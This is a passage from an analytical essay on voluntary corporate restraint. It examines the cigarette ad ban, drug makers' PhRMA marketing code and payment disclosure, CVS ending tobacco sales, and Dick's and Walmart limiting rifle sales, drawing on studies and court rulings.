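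In 1972, after the ban took effect, Americans smoked a record 554 billion cigarettes, 3% more than the year before. Some analysts attributed the increase to growth in the number of people aged 25 to 44, who smoked heavily, and others thought the ban would take years to work because young adults had grown up with the commercials. Banzhaf blamed the loss of the messages against smoking, which stations ran far less often once the FCC ruled that they no longer had to. His explanation fits the timing, since sales per person slipped while the messages aired often and total sales reached a record after they became scarce. But the commercials and most of the messages disappeared at the same time, so their effects cannot be separated using national sales.

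British cigarette sales rose from 112 billion in 1965, the year commercials left television there, to 119.1 billion in 1967. This seemed to support the view that bans do nothing, but the figures do not show how many cigarettes people would have bought without a ban. Later comparisons deserve even more suspicion. Davis (2008), in *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*, used the industry's own documents to show that the company had secretly written two influential reports from the 1980s, both of which concluded that advertising bans did not significantly reduce smoking.

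The ban benefited the companies by ending their most expensive form of competition and most of the free anti-smoking messages, while leaving every other medium open to them. The withdrawal from broadcasting has held ever since and belongs under "held once law bound rivals". The companies resisted other limits, however. When the Food and Drug Administration issued rules restricting the sale and advertising of cigarettes in August 1996, several of them sued, arguing that the agency had no authority over tobacco and that the advertising limits violated their freedom of speech, as *Reducing Tobacco Use* recounts.

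## Drug makers' marketing codes and the payment disclosure law

American drug companies, like the cigarette makers, wrote a marketing code while the government was already acting against them. Their trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), adopted it in April 2002 to limit what members could give to doctors. Unlike the cigarette code, PhRMA's code has never had an outside administrator who could fine companies, but it has lasted much longer, mainly because prosecutors and state legislators used it.

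### What companies gave doctors

Doctors choose prescription drugs, though patients take them and insurers or the government usually pay for them, so drug companies aim much of their marketing at doctors. The most ordinary gifts were pens, memo pads and meals. *Self-Regulation and the Relationship of Physicians with the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Thomas, 2005) also lists educational trips, consulting fees and research grants. *A National Survey of Physician–Industry Relationships* (Campbell, Gruen and colleagues, 2007) cites a 2001 survey in which 92% of doctors reported receiving free drug samples and 61% reported meals, event tickets or free travel.

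Many doctors thought these contacts were useful because sales representatives told them about new drugs and left samples for patients. But Thomas reviews research suggesting that a gift of any size creates a feeling of debt, and that people struggle to notice biases that serve their own interests. If so, capping the value of gifts removes less influence than it seems to.

Some of this marketing was already a crime. The federal anti-kickback statute forbids companies from giving anything of value to induce the use of a product that a federal insurance programme pays for. The lawyer Labson (2003) explains in *The PhRMA Code* that the statute is so broad that companies could not easily tell lawful marketing from unlawful. In 1991 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, who polices fraud against federal health insurance, said that for certain arrangements there was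 "no way to predict the degree of risk".

The prosecution of TAP Pharmaceuticals, a joint venture of Abbott Laboratories and Takeda, gave companies a clearer idea of the risk. TAP had given urologists free or discounted supplies of Lupron, a prostate cancer drug, and encouraged them to bill Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, at the average wholesale price. The doctors kept the difference. TAP also hired doctors as "consultants" without asking them to do anything, and offered seminars that came with free trips. In October 2001 it agreed to pay $875 million to settle criminal and civil charges. Thomas describes PhRMA's code, which followed six months later, as a response to the case.

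The code was therefore partly a promise to obey a law that prosecutors had started to enforce. It was self-restraint only where it stopped companies from giving things that prosecutors would probably have ignored.

### The 2002 code and the inspector general

Under the 2002 code, companies could no longer take doctors golfing or give them theatre tickets. They could still provide modest meals alongside a sales presentation, items worth up to $100 that mainly benefited patients, such as stethoscopes, and cheap office supplies such as pens and notepads. They could also pay doctors to consult or give talks if the company really needed the service and paid a fair market price. They could not offer anything in exchange for a promise to prescribe.

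Despite the rule on entertainment, companies could still entertain doctors at consultants' meetings and speaker training, as long as the entertainment took up less time and attention than the business, according to *The 2009 Revision to the PhRMA Code on Interactions with Healthcare Professionals* (Dorfman, 2009). A company that could not invite a doctor to play golf could therefore hire the doctor as a speaker and provide golf after the training.

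Giving up the small gifts may have cost the companies little. Much of this spending probably only offset rivals' spending, as with the cigarette makers' television commercials, so companies that stopped together could all save money. A company that stopped alone might have found doctors less willing to see its sales representatives.

The code was voluntary and had no penalties, but in May 2003 the inspector general gave companies a stronger reason to follow it. Her office used the code as a benchmark in its guidance to drug manufacturers, which is reprinted in the Senate Finance Committee's *Use of Educational Grants by Pharmaceutical Manufacturers* (2007). According to the guidance, following the code would not protect a company "as a matter of law", but it would "substantially reduce the risk of fraud and abuse" and help show good faith. Breaking the code was not in itself illegal, but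 it would make it harder for a company to persuade a prosecutor that its gifts were innocent. Labson thought this endorsement ensured that companies would follow the code. The endorsement also affected companies outside PhRMA, since the anti-kickback statute applies to everyone.

The Senate committee's staff were less confident about guidelines that companies "are not mandated to follow". They had written to the 23 largest drug manufacturers about grants for the courses doctors take to keep their licences. Companies had used these grants to promote their newer and more expensive drugs, sometimes for uses regulators had not approved. By 2007 the companies had adopted policies to separate grants from marketing. But of the 76 course providers the accrediting body reviewed in 2005 and 2006, 18 had broken at least one of the standards meant to keep courses independent. A provider could keep its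 accreditation for up to nine years after a violation.

The report also cites two settlements over the promotion of drugs for unapproved uses, in which Warner-Lambert paid $430 million in 2004 and Serono paid $704 million in 2005. Settlements from these years are poor evidence of how well the code worked, because prosecutors often take years to finish a case. The Warner-Lambert case began with a whistleblower's lawsuit in 1996.

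### The 2009 revision

PhRMA revised the code in July 2008, effective January 2009. By then Congress had held hearings on drug marketing, prosecutors were still bringing cases, and a group of academic doctors had called for a ban on nearly all gifts. Ropes & Gray (2008), a law firm that advises drug companies, called the revisions limited. It thought that, apart from the main changes, they generally wrote down what companies were already doing because of the inspector general's guidance and the agreements companies sign when settling fraud cases.

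The new version, PhRMA's *Code on Interactions with Healthcare Professionals*, ended the exception for entertainment. It also barred pens, mugs and stethoscopes, though a company could still give a medical textbook worth up to $100. Sales representatives could provide meals only in a doctor's office or a hospital. According to one of the questions and answers at the end, a company would break the code by training 300 speakers at a golf resort with a few hours of golf and meals of lobster and filet mignon.

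Companies could still pay doctors to speak, but each was to cap what it paid any one doctor in speaking fees in a year. PhRMA set no figure and told companies to choose their caps "individually and independently". It may have worried that an agreed limit would break antitrust law, as the cigarette makers had worried about their own code.

Under the revision, PhRMA would also list a company on its website if the company publicly committed to the code and its chief executive and chief compliance officer certified every year that it had "policies and procedures in place to foster compliance". They do not have to certify that staff have complied. The only penalty the code provides is possible absence from this list. PhRMA forwards any complaint to the company's compliance officer. It also encourages companies to have an outsider check their policies every three years, and Merck's *Statement on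 PhRMA Revised Marketing Code* (2024) says that Merck does both the yearly certification and the outside check.

### What doctors reported

Campbell and colleagues ran the first national survey after the code. Between November 2003 and June 2004 they wrote to doctors in six specialties, and 1,662 of the 3,167 eligible doctors replied. *Physician professionalism and changes in physician-industry relationships from 2004 to 2009* (Campbell, Rao and colleagues, 2010) reports a 2009 survey that received 1,891 replies from a sample of 2,938 (64.4%). The table shows how many doctors had received each benefit in the previous year.

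| Benefit | 2003–04 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Food or drink | 83% | 70.6% |
| Drug samples | 78% | 63.8% |
| Costs of meetings and courses | 35% | 18.3% |
| Payments for services | 28% | 14.1% |
| Any of these or other benefits | 94% | 83.8% |

In the first survey, 7% of doctors said they had received tickets to cultural or sporting events, although the code had been in force for the whole year in question. If the sample was representative, that was about 17,000 doctors in the six specialties. Not all of these tickets broke the code, since the question also covered makers of medical devices and companies outside PhRMA. The 2001 survey combined tickets with meals and travel, so it is impossible to tell whether tickets had become rarer.

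Sales visits did not become less frequent after the code. Family doctors reported 16 meetings a month with company representatives in 2003–04, and doctors in every specialty except anaesthesiology reported more than the average of 4.4 found in an earlier review. The researchers thought this could reflect heavier marketing or differences in how the studies were done.

The fall between 2004 and 2009 is clearer because the second survey repeated the first one's questions, although it also included psychiatrists, who had the fewest ties to industry. It is harder to say how much of the fall the code caused. American Medical News (2010) mentions closer scrutiny of doctors' ties to companies, the prospect of public disclosure and a shortage of new drugs to promote. The figures for samples also suggest other causes, since every version of the code allowed samples, yet the share of doctors receiving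 them fell by 14 percentage points, slightly more than the share receiving food.

In 2009, 35.5% of doctors who refused gifts from drug makers said they had never prescribed a brand-name drug when an equivalent generic was available, compared with 23.2% of those who accepted gifts (MinnPost, 2010). This does not prove that the gifts changed what doctors prescribed, because doctors who already preferred brand-name drugs may have been happier to see drug representatives.

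### States turn the code into law

California was the first state to make the code itself compulsory. From July 2005 it required drug companies doing business there to adopt a compliance programme that included policies for following the PhRMA code, and to update the programme within six months of any revision, according to Crowell & Moring's *PhRMA Updates Marketing Code for Interacting with Healthcare Professionals* (2008). This made a trade association's voluntary rules a legal duty even for companies that had never joined it, and let the industry change part of what California law required by revising its own code.

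Massachusetts passed a law in 2008 that required the state's health department to write a marketing code at least as strict as PhRMA's, with fines of up to $5,000 for each violation. In 2012 it relaxed the rules to let companies buy doctors modest meals in restaurants. Minnesota had limited gifts to doctors since 1993, and Vermont banned most of them, including meals, in 2009. By March 2004, according to Thomas, Maine, Vermont, Nevada and New Mexico required companies to disclose what they spent on marketing to doctors.

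These differences between states let researchers compare bans with disclosure. King and Bearman (2017), in *Gifts and Influence*, examined 189 million prescriptions for psychiatric drugs written from 2005 to 2009, and followed four newly marketed drugs. The drugs' market shares were 39% to 83% lower in states that banned gifts. Disclosure laws were associated with a much smaller reduction. Doctors in states that ban gifts may already have been more sceptical, so the law may not account for the whole difference.

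Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair (2012), in *Effect of Physician Payment Disclosure Laws on Prescribing*, studied Maine and West Virginia, which required drug companies to report payments to doctors. The laws had little or no effect on whether doctors switched patients from brand-name drugs to generics, and did not reduce the cost of prescriptions. The study is probably a weak test of whether publicity changes prescribing, because patients in these states could not easily look up their own doctor.

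### The Sunshine Act and Open Payments

In March 2010 Congress passed the Physician Payments Sunshine Act as part of the Affordable Care Act. It requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they give to doctors and teaching hospitals, and the government publishes the reports under the names of the recipients. A company can still pay a doctor any sum that the kickback law allows, provided that it reports the payment. Congress set fines of up to $100,000 for each payment that a company knowingly fails to report, with a limit of $1 million a year. The act overrides state laws that require the same information, but not state bans on gifts.

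The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the database, called Open Payments, which covers payments from August 2013 onward. CMS does not judge the payments and leaves the data "open to individual interpretation". For 2026, companies need not report an item worth less than $13.82 unless the doctor's total from that company passes $138.13 in the year, according to CMS's *Data Collection*.

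The database let researchers study the modest meals that PhRMA's code permits. DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries*, matched the first five months of data with Medicare prescriptions for four brand-name drugs. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had received a single meal promoting one of the drugs had higher odds of prescribing it than doctors who had received none, about 1.2 times as high for a cholesterol drug and 2.2 times as high for an antidepressant. The study cannot separate the effect of the meal from that of the sales talk, or rule out that companies fed doctors who already liked their drugs. Still, it gives little support to the idea that cheap meals are harmless.

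Public disclosure has not reduced total payments. The table compares the two latest years, using figures from CMS (2025) and PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* (2026).

| Type of payment | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General (meals, travel, speaking, consulting and so on) | $3.33 billion | $3.92 billion |
| Research | $8.52 billion | $9.50 billion |
| Doctors' ownership stakes in companies | $1.34 billion | $1.25 billion |

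Total payments reached a record $14.67 billion in 2025, according to Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025* (2026). General payments, the kind closest to marketing, rose 18% in a year. In 2025 the database listed 667,898 physicians and 362,261 other practitioners, such as physician assistants and specialist nurses.

These totals include device makers, which PhRMA's code doesn't cover, and the largest share is for research. The American Medical Association says that payments do not necessarily imply undue influence. Payments might also have grown faster without disclosure. But the law lets companies keep paying doctors as long as the payments are made public, which is a much weaker limit than the treaty that stopped DuPont and its rivals from making CFCs.

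### Novartis and the speaker programmes

Dorfman credits the 2002 code with ending some of the worst excesses in drug marketing. The strongest evidence against him is the record of Novartis, a PhRMA member. In July 2020 it agreed to pay $678 million to settle federal and state claims that it had paid doctors over $100 million to prescribe its drugs. It paid them through speaker programmes, events at which a company pays one doctor to tell others about a drug, usually over a meal. Prosecutors said that many were social evenings at expensive restaurants with little or no discussion of medicine, and that some never took place.

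The conduct ran from January 2002 to November 2011. The code was in force for all but the first six months of that period, and the annual certification system for almost three years. The code had included rules against sham consulting and entertainment from the start. Prosecutors stopped the payments through a case that began with a whistleblower and took years to settle.

Novartis is a single company, and the surveys did find a real fall in gifts. The share of doctors taking payments for services halved between 2004 and 2009, and consulting fell the most, by 61%. But the surveys counted doctors, not dollars, so a company could have paid fewer doctors and given each of them more. The code also had much less effect on payments for speaking than on pens. PhRMA could ban pens outright and anyone could see whether a company had complied, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company paid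 a speaker for the talk or for prescriptions.

Mondaq's *PhRMA Releases Updated Code on Interactions with Health Care Professionals* (2019) describes that year's update as consistent with earlier versions. On 16 November 2020, four months after the settlement, the inspector general issued a special alert about the "inherent fraud and abuse risks" of speaker programmes. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *PhRMA's Updated Code for Industry Addresses Speaker Programs, Meals* (2021) reports that PhRMA announced a stricter code the following August.

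The current version of PhRMA's *Code on Interactions with Health Care Professionals* took effect in January 2022. Companies may not provide alcohol at speaker programmes, hold them at luxury resorts or high-end restaurants, or choose speakers for the revenue their prescriptions bring in. They should invite only people who need the information, and doctors should not normally attend more than one programme on the same topic. These attendance rules do not apply to programmes without a meal. Most of the rules address practices that prosecutors had described in the Novartis case, but the code remains voluntary.

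PhRMA does not appear to have revised its code since then. The device makers' association updated its code in October 2025 (Cannatti, 2026, *AdvaMed Modernizes Its Code Of Ethics For The Digital Era*).

The limits on small gifts and entertainment seem to have lasted and fit best under "held once law bound rivals", because the kickback statute, and in some states a gift law, also restrained competitors. The Sunshine Act did not restrain them, because it does not limit gifts. The limits on paid speaking "collapsed" at Novartis, and the stricter 2022 rules are "still running".

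## Two retailers: CVS drops tobacco, Dick's drops assault-style rifles

The drug makers wrote their marketing code together, but two large American retailers acted without their rivals when they stopped selling legal products that kill people. CVS, then the country's second-largest drugstore chain, stopped selling tobacco in 2014. Dick's Sporting Goods, one of the four largest sellers of firearms, stopped selling assault-style rifles twice, in 2012 and 2018. After the first decision, it sold them again through another chain it owned.

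### What CVS gave up and what it hoped to gain

On 5 February 2014 CVS announced that its more than 7,600 stores would stop selling cigarettes, cigars and chewing tobacco by 1 October. It ended sales on 3 September and changed its name that day from CVS Caremark to CVS Health, according to Chain Store Age's *CVS Caremark changes name to CVS Health as stores stop selling tobacco* (2014).

CVS expected to lose about $2 billion in sales a year, about $1.5 billion from tobacco and $500 million from other things tobacco customers bought, according to Chain Store Age's *CVS will cease tobacco sales in October*. The company estimated the lost profit at 17 cents a share. Analysts expected revenue of $132.9 billion and a profit of $4.47 a share for 2014, according to Lincoln Daily News' *CVS to become first major U.S. drugstore to drop cigarettes*, so CVS was giving up 1.5% of its revenue and 3.8%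 of its profit. PBS quoted a *Forbes* estimate that CVS would lose 40% of its profit, which must be a mistake.

By these figures, a dollar spent by a tobacco customer earned CVS about two and a half times as much as its average dollar of revenue. This is partly because much of the company's revenue passed through Caremark, which ran prescription drug plans for employers and insurers and kept only a small part of the money. Still, tobacco was good business for CVS, unlike the low-margin CFCs that DuPont gave up.

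CVS told investors that the decision would not change its profit forecast for 2014 or its five-year projections, according to Drug Store News. The company said it had found "incremental opportunities" to make up for the lost profit but did not name them. Troyen Brennan, its chief medical officer, told *Forbes* that dropping tobacco would be a "competitive advantage" in making deals with physicians. The Christian Science Monitor's *CVS tobacco ban* reported that the company's leaders expected the ban to bring in more work with doctors and hospitals.

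That expectation was reasonable because CVS also ran walk-in clinics and drug plans, and its customers in those businesses and its pharmacies were paying to treat diseases that smoking causes or worsens. Advising patients on high blood pressure and selling them cigarettes at the same visit made CVS an awkward partner. In October 2014, CVS also used its decision against competitors by offering employers a drug plan that charged members extra for filling prescriptions at pharmacies that sold tobacco.

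CVS is therefore a borderline case of self-restraint, since it did not expect to fall short of its forecasts. But it could have pursued at least some of the new business while still selling cigarettes, and in that sense it did give something up. Its later growth doesn't show whether it sacrificed profit, because much of that growth came from acquisitions such as Aetna, the health insurer it bought in 2018.

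The stores themselves probably lost money. In *What Happens When a Retailer Drops a Product Category?*, Goli and Chintagunta (2021) studied a national pharmacy chain that ended tobacco sales. They do not name it, but CVS was the only national chain to have done so. Smokers made fewer trips to its stores for tobacco. Nonsmokers came more often, but their extra visits did not appear to make up for the loss. At rival pharmacies near the chain's stores, each 1% rise in cigarette sales came with a 0.04% rise in sales of other goods.

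Summaries of the study differ on which of the chain's sales fell by up to 4%. *Banning Unhealthy Products in Plea for Public Health Has Financial Downfalls* (2021), a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, applies the figure to products other than tobacco. *Unhealthy Sales*, from the Foster School of Business at Goli's own university, applies it to all the store's sales. In both accounts, the chain lost sales of other products as well as cigarettes.

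### What smokers did

Smokers who could not buy cigarettes at CVS could usually buy them nearby, so other shops might have picked up nearly all the lost sales. CVS had told reporters that it doubted the change would reduce smoking, according to Glantz (2014), in *CVS pharmacies end the sale of cigarettes (including e-cigarettes until FDA regulation)*. Glantz, who ran a tobacco research centre at the University of California, San Francisco, thought this too pessimistic. Displays behind shop counters had become an important way for cigarette makers to reach customers after they stopped advertising on radio and television in 1971, and he expected that removing the displays would help people who had quit to stay off cigarettes.

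A year after CVS stopped selling tobacco, Fortune (2015) reported the company's finding that smokers in 13 states had bought 95 million fewer packs of cigarettes over eight months, while purchases of nicotine patches rose 4% just after the change. CVS paid for the full study, *Impact of CVS Pharmacy’s Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)* (Polinski, Howell and colleagues, 2017), and employed all six researchers at the time.

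For the first part of the study, Polinski and colleagues used a panel of households that scan and report everything they buy. They grouped the 8,952 households that had bought cigarettes between June and August 2014 by where they had bought them, then followed the households for a year. They counted a household as having stopped if it bought no cigarettes for six months.

| Where the household bought cigarettes | Households | Median packs bought in the three months | Stopped buying |
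|---|---|---|---|
| Only at CVS | 185 | 4 | 31% |
| At CVS and elsewhere | 453 | 26 | 11% |
| Only elsewhere | 8,314 | 10 | 19% |

The raw percentages are misleading because households that bought cigarettes only at CVS were light, occasional buyers. More than two-thirds of them had bought cigarettes in just one of the three months, and such a household may easily go half a year without buying any. After adjusting for this, income, age and other differences, the researchers found that CVS-only households were 38% more likely to stop buying cigarettes than households that had never bought them at CVS, with a margin of error from 6% to 81%. Households that had bought at both CVS and other shops were no more likely to stop than those that had never bought at CVS.

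The 38% is the relative difference between two rates of stopping, not the share of CVS's customers who quit. If 58 of the 185 households stopped, and that was 38% more than would have stopped otherwise, the decision accounts for about 16 households out of nearly 9,000. HuffPost's *CVS Decision To Stop Selling Cigarettes Changed Customers' Lives* reported instead that CVS-only smokers were 38% less likely to buy tobacco.

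The researchers also compared CVS-only households with similar ones a year earlier, when CVS still sold cigarettes. The share that stopped rose from 17% to 27%, while among all other households it stayed at 12%. This makes it less likely that CVS-only households were just more inclined to stop anyway, but the comparison rests on 20 households in one year and 25 in the next.

The second part of the study used retail sales records. Polinski and colleagues compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15% of the market with Colorado, Oregon and Washington, where it had no stores. Cigarette purchases did not change immediately in September 2014, but over the next eight months they fell in the CVS states by 0.14 packs per smoker per month relative to the other three.

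That figure describes a gap that widened each month. Smokers bought 0.14 fewer packs in the first month, 0.28 fewer in the second and about 1.1 fewer in the eighth, which adds up to roughly 5 packs each, or 95 million in all. A gap that grows this steadily is odd if its cause was removing cigarettes on a single day. CVS's anti-smoking advertising may have worked slowly, but cigarette sales in the three western states may also have been following a different trend for other reasons.

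The size of the fall is also doubtful. The researchers describe it as 1% of cigarette sales in the 13 states, but if 5 packs were 1% of what the average smoker bought in eight months, that smoker would have been buying more than two packs a day, about three times what daily smokers report. The fall was therefore either larger than 1% or smaller than 5 packs.

The sales that CVS gave up suggest that the drop was smaller than 95 million packs. At about $6 a pack, $1.5 billion would buy 250 million packs a year, or some 167 million in eight months, across all of CVS's stores. For purchases to fall by 95 million packs in 13 states, smokers would have had to go without more than half of the packs CVS would have sold nationally. That is hard to believe, because cigarettes are addictive and sold almost everywhere, and the household data showed no effect on people who already bought at other shops.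 The estimate's margin of error, from 39 million to 152 million packs, is wide enough that many more of the purchases could have moved to other shops.

*Cigarettes smoked among daily and non-daily smokers following CVS Health's tobacco-free pharmacy* (Phillips, Ahern and colleagues, 2022), which CVS did not fund, used a government survey conducted in July 2014, January 2015 and May 2015 to compare smoking in metropolitan areas where CVS had different shares of local pharmacies. It found no significant change among 10,759 daily smokers. Among 3,055 people who smoked only on some days, those in the third of areas with the largest CVS share cut down by about 0.4 of a cigarette on each day they smoked, from an average of around four.

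Phillips and colleagues ran the same analysis for Rite Aid, a rival chain that had changed nothing, and found no effect. That strengthens their case that CVS's decision caused the change. But they had only one survey from before the decision, so they could not check whether smoking was already falling faster in CVS areas than elsewhere.

Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the share of smokers who tried to quit rose by 1.1 percentage points in counties with the most CVS stores per person, compared with counties that had none (Ali, Neff and colleagues, 2018, *The Impact of the CVS Removal of Tobacco Products on Cigarette Consumption*). They found no effect on whether people smoked daily or only on some days.

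The studies measured different things, which explains much of the gap between their results. A household that stops buying cigarettes may contain somebody who has quit or somebody who now borrows them, and an attempt to quit often fails. The studies agree better on who was affected. The CVS-only households bought few cigarettes, and the people who cut down in the government survey were occasional smokers. Occasional smokers are more likely to buy on impulse, so a missing display matters more to them than to someone who smokes 14 cigarettes a day, who will go to another shop.

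CVS's decision therefore probably reduced smoking a little, mostly among light smokers. However, Chicago Booth Review's *Should Drug Stores Be in the Tobacco Business?*, which describes Goli and Chintagunta's research, reports little evidence that such decisions change smokers' overall behaviour. Pharmacies sold only about 4.5% of American cigarettes in 2009, so no single chain could have done much more.

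### Rival pharmacies and the laws that bound some of them

In March 2014 more than two dozen state attorneys general urged CVS's large competitors to follow it in dropping tobacco. None of them did. Ali and colleagues noted that CVS was still the only one of the five largest pharmacy chains that did not sell tobacco in 2017. Target, the discount chain, had stopped selling cigarettes in 1996.

Walgreens, Rite Aid and Walmart all stopped selling e-cigarettes in 2019, during an outbreak of lung injuries linked to vaping and as regulators prepared new limits, but they kept selling ordinary cigarettes. In March 2022 Walmart ended cigarette sales in some of its stores, according to TimesDaily's *Walmart to end cigarette sales in some stores*. Walgreens had not announced a chain-wide end to tobacco sales when Sycamore Partners, a private equity firm, bought it in 2025. Rite Aid has closed all its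 stores after two bankruptcies, according to IBTimes UK's *Walgreens Store Closures 2026* (2026). CVS has closed more than 1,100 stores since 2022 and still does not sell tobacco in the rest.

Laws forced some of CVS's competitors to stop selling tobacco. San Francisco banned tobacco sales in pharmacies in 2008 and Boston followed, both before CVS's decision. Other towns in California and Massachusetts passed similar rules. Massachusetts adopted a statewide ban in 2018 and New York in 2020. In Massachusetts towns with bans, Goli and Chintagunta found that drugstores lost sales of other goods too, much as CVS had. These laws do not stop other shops from selling cigarettes, so pharmacies still lose customers to petrol stations and convenience stores.

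Congress has not passed such a ban, and in most of the country CVS's rivals have been free to sell tobacco throughout. CVS's restraint therefore counts as "held alone".

### Dick's removes the rifles twice

An assault-style rifle is a semi-automatic rifle modelled on a military weapon, such as the AR-15. It fires one shot each time the user pulls the trigger and usually takes a detachable magazine. The gun industry prefers the term "modern sporting rifle". Federal law has allowed the sale of these rifles since a ten-year ban expired in 2004, though several states prohibit it.

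In December 2012 a gunman used an assault-style rifle to murder 26 children and adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Dick's removed such rifles from its stores soon afterwards (Casey, *Taking a Stand Against Gun Violence Pays Off for Dick's Sporting Goods*). But in 2013 it opened the first store in Field & Stream, its separate chain for hunters and anglers, and sold assault-style rifles there.

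Dick's acknowledged this on 28 February 2018, when it announced that it had removed the rifles from all Dick's stores after Sandy Hook and would now remove them from all 35 Field & Stream stores. The company could say it had kept its word, since the first removal applied to stores carrying the Dick's name. But within a year of the 2012 withdrawal, it had gone back to profiting from the rifles under a brand that fewer people connected with it.

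The second decision followed the murder of 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida, on 14 February 2018. Ed Stack, the chief executive and the founder's son, learned that Dick's had legally sold the gunman a shotgun, though he had not used it in the attack. "We sold that kid in Parkland a shotgun," Stack said in *How Dick’s sporting goods is building a post-gun future* (Wahba, 2019). Two weeks after the shooting, Dick's stopped selling assault-style rifles and high-capacity magazines in all its stores. It also refused to sell any gun to people under 21, although federal law let licensed dealers sell rifles and shotguns to 18-year-olds.

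Stack had considered leaving the gun business entirely. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dick’s Sporting Goods CEO says overhauled gun policies cost the company* summarises his memoir, in which he says he decided against it because it would punish law-abiding customers, some of whom had shopped at Dick's for sixty years. Dick's also had a commercial reason to keep selling guns, since hunters bought coats, boots and other expensive gear.

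Dick's then destroyed about $5 million worth of unsold rifles and sold them as scrap metal instead of returning them to the manufacturers. This kept those guns from other dealers, although manufacturers could make more. The rifles were worth well under a thousandth of the company's annual sales, but their destruction enraged the National Rifle Association, which accused Dick's of punishing law-abiding citizens. Customers boycotted the chain and more than 60 employees quit. Some gun makers, including Mossberg and Springfield Armory, stopped doing business with Dick's.

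Stack also told Wahba that "Assault-style rifles should be banned", and in 2019 he joined 145 chief executives in pressing Senate leaders to require background checks on all gun sales. Congress did not pass a federal ban, which would have helped Dick's by preventing the customers it lost from buying the rifles elsewhere.

### Three estimates of what Dick's lost

Stack and journalists have given three figures for the cost of the 2018 decision, and they measure different things.

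| Figure | What it appears to measure |
|---|---|
| $150 million | Sales lost because of the new policy, as Stack put it to Bloomberg in March 2019 |
| $250 million | Sales the executives expected to lose when they made the decision |
| $300 million | Sales lost in 2018 when customers left for other gun sellers |

The middle figure causes the most confusion. Stack gave it to CBS News in October 2019, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported it as what the policy had cost. Casey says it was his team's projection of lost sales. A conservative group, the National Center for Public Policy Research, later called it a loss of shareholder value, which is wrong on either account. Lost sales also overstate lost profit, and Dick's earned less on guns than on most of its other goods.

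Dick's same-store sales, which leave out the effect of opening and closing shops, fell 3.1% in the financial year that ended in February 2019. On annual sales of about $8.4 billion, that is roughly $260 million, and Stack blamed guns for much of it. The $150 million estimate is well within that fall. Wahba's $300 million estimate exceeds it, so it can be right only if other departments grew or if it includes customers who left for other reasons. Dick's has never published its gun sales, so nobody outside the company can check any of the three estimates.

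The customers went to Cabela's, Bass Pro and what Wahba calls countless local dealers. Bass Pro had bought Cabela's in 2017, so the two largest beneficiaries had the same owner. Nobody appears to have studied whether Dick's decision reduced total sales of assault-style rifles, as researchers did with cigarettes after CVS stopped selling them. A large share of the lost sales probably went to other sellers, because someone who wants a particular rifle plans the purchase and will travel for it, more like a daily smoker than an occasional one.

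Same-store sales at Dick's recovered quickly, rising 3.2% in the second quarter of 2019, the best result since 2016. By that October Dick's had removed all guns from 125 of its 727 main stores to see what would sell better in the space. It had also just sold eight Field & Stream stores. Later it removed guns from hundreds more of its stores. These removals are weaker evidence of restraint than the 2018 decision, because Dick's was also replacing a low-margin department that had lost many of its customers.

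In early 2024 Dick's stopped selling guns at the last three of its Maine stores that still carried them, after an army reservist had killed 18 people in Lewiston the previous October. It also reported that sales in the last quarter of its 2023 financial year were the highest in its history. Casey presents this as proof that taking a stand pays off. But Americans spent heavily on sports equipment after 2020, and the record quarter does not show how much Dick's would have sold if it had kept selling the rifles.

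Dick's has not announced a return to selling assault-style rifles since 2018, and its competitors can still sell them in most states. Dick's restraint therefore counts as "held alone".

### Walmart and the church that wanted a vote

In 1993 Walmart, the largest American retailer, stopped selling handguns everywhere except Alaska, but it was still selling assault-style rifles at the time of Sandy Hook. Trinity Wall Street, a wealthy Episcopal parish in Manhattan that owned Walmart shares, tried to change this through the company's annual meeting.

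Trinity proposed that a committee of Walmart's board oversee how the company decided whether to sell products that endangered public safety, could damage its reputation or would offend the values it promoted. The proposal gave guns with high-capacity magazines as an example, but did not ask Walmart to stop selling the rifles. American securities rules let shareholders who meet certain conditions put a proposal in the material a company sends out before its annual meeting, for all shareholders to vote on. A company may leave out a proposal about its "ordinary business operations", unless the proposal raises a social issue important enough to go beyond them.

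Walmart left the proposal out of its 2014 material after the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these rules, indicated they would not object. Trinity sued. A federal judge in Delaware ruled for the church, reasoning that the proposal asked the board to oversee a policy and left decisions about individual products to managers.

In *Trinity Wall Street v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2015), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit reversed that ruling. The judges looked past the proposal's form to its subject, which was what Walmart should sell. They accepted that gun violence was an important social issue. But they held that choosing what to sell is the core of managers' work at a retailer with thousands of products, and that an issue bearing directly on that choice will rarely go beyond ordinary business.

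One of the three judges agreed that Walmart could leave out the proposal but thought this test was too strict. She thought an important social issue could be part of a company's ordinary business and still deserve a shareholder vote. That October the SEC's staff said they would follow her approach, which allowed shareholders to bring more proposals to a vote than the ruling did.

The ruling limits what shareholders can put to a vote but does not stop managers from acting. The business judgment rule protects directors whether they give up a profitable product or keep it. Trinity's proposal would probably have lost anyway, since the Walton family owned about half of Walmart's shares. Even a defeat by a wide margin can embarrass a company, but the ruling kept the proposal from reaching a vote.

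In August 2015, seven weeks after the court published its opinion, Walmart announced that it would stop selling assault-style rifles, saying customers were buying fewer of them. If that was the real reason, the decision was not self-restraint. After the announcement, Trinity gave up trying to take the case to the Supreme Court.

On the day of Dick's announcement in 2018, Walmart also raised its minimum age for buying guns to 21, making it the only large rival to quickly match part of what Dick's had done. Walmart's later limits were more clearly connected to harm. In the summer of 2019, shootings at its stores killed 24 people, most of them in El Paso, Texas. That September the company said it would stop selling ammunition for handguns and military-style rifles, and would end handgun sales in Alaska. It expected its share of the American ammunition market to fall from about 20% to between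 6% and 9%. It continued to sell hunting rifles and shotguns.

### Control, margins and something else to sell

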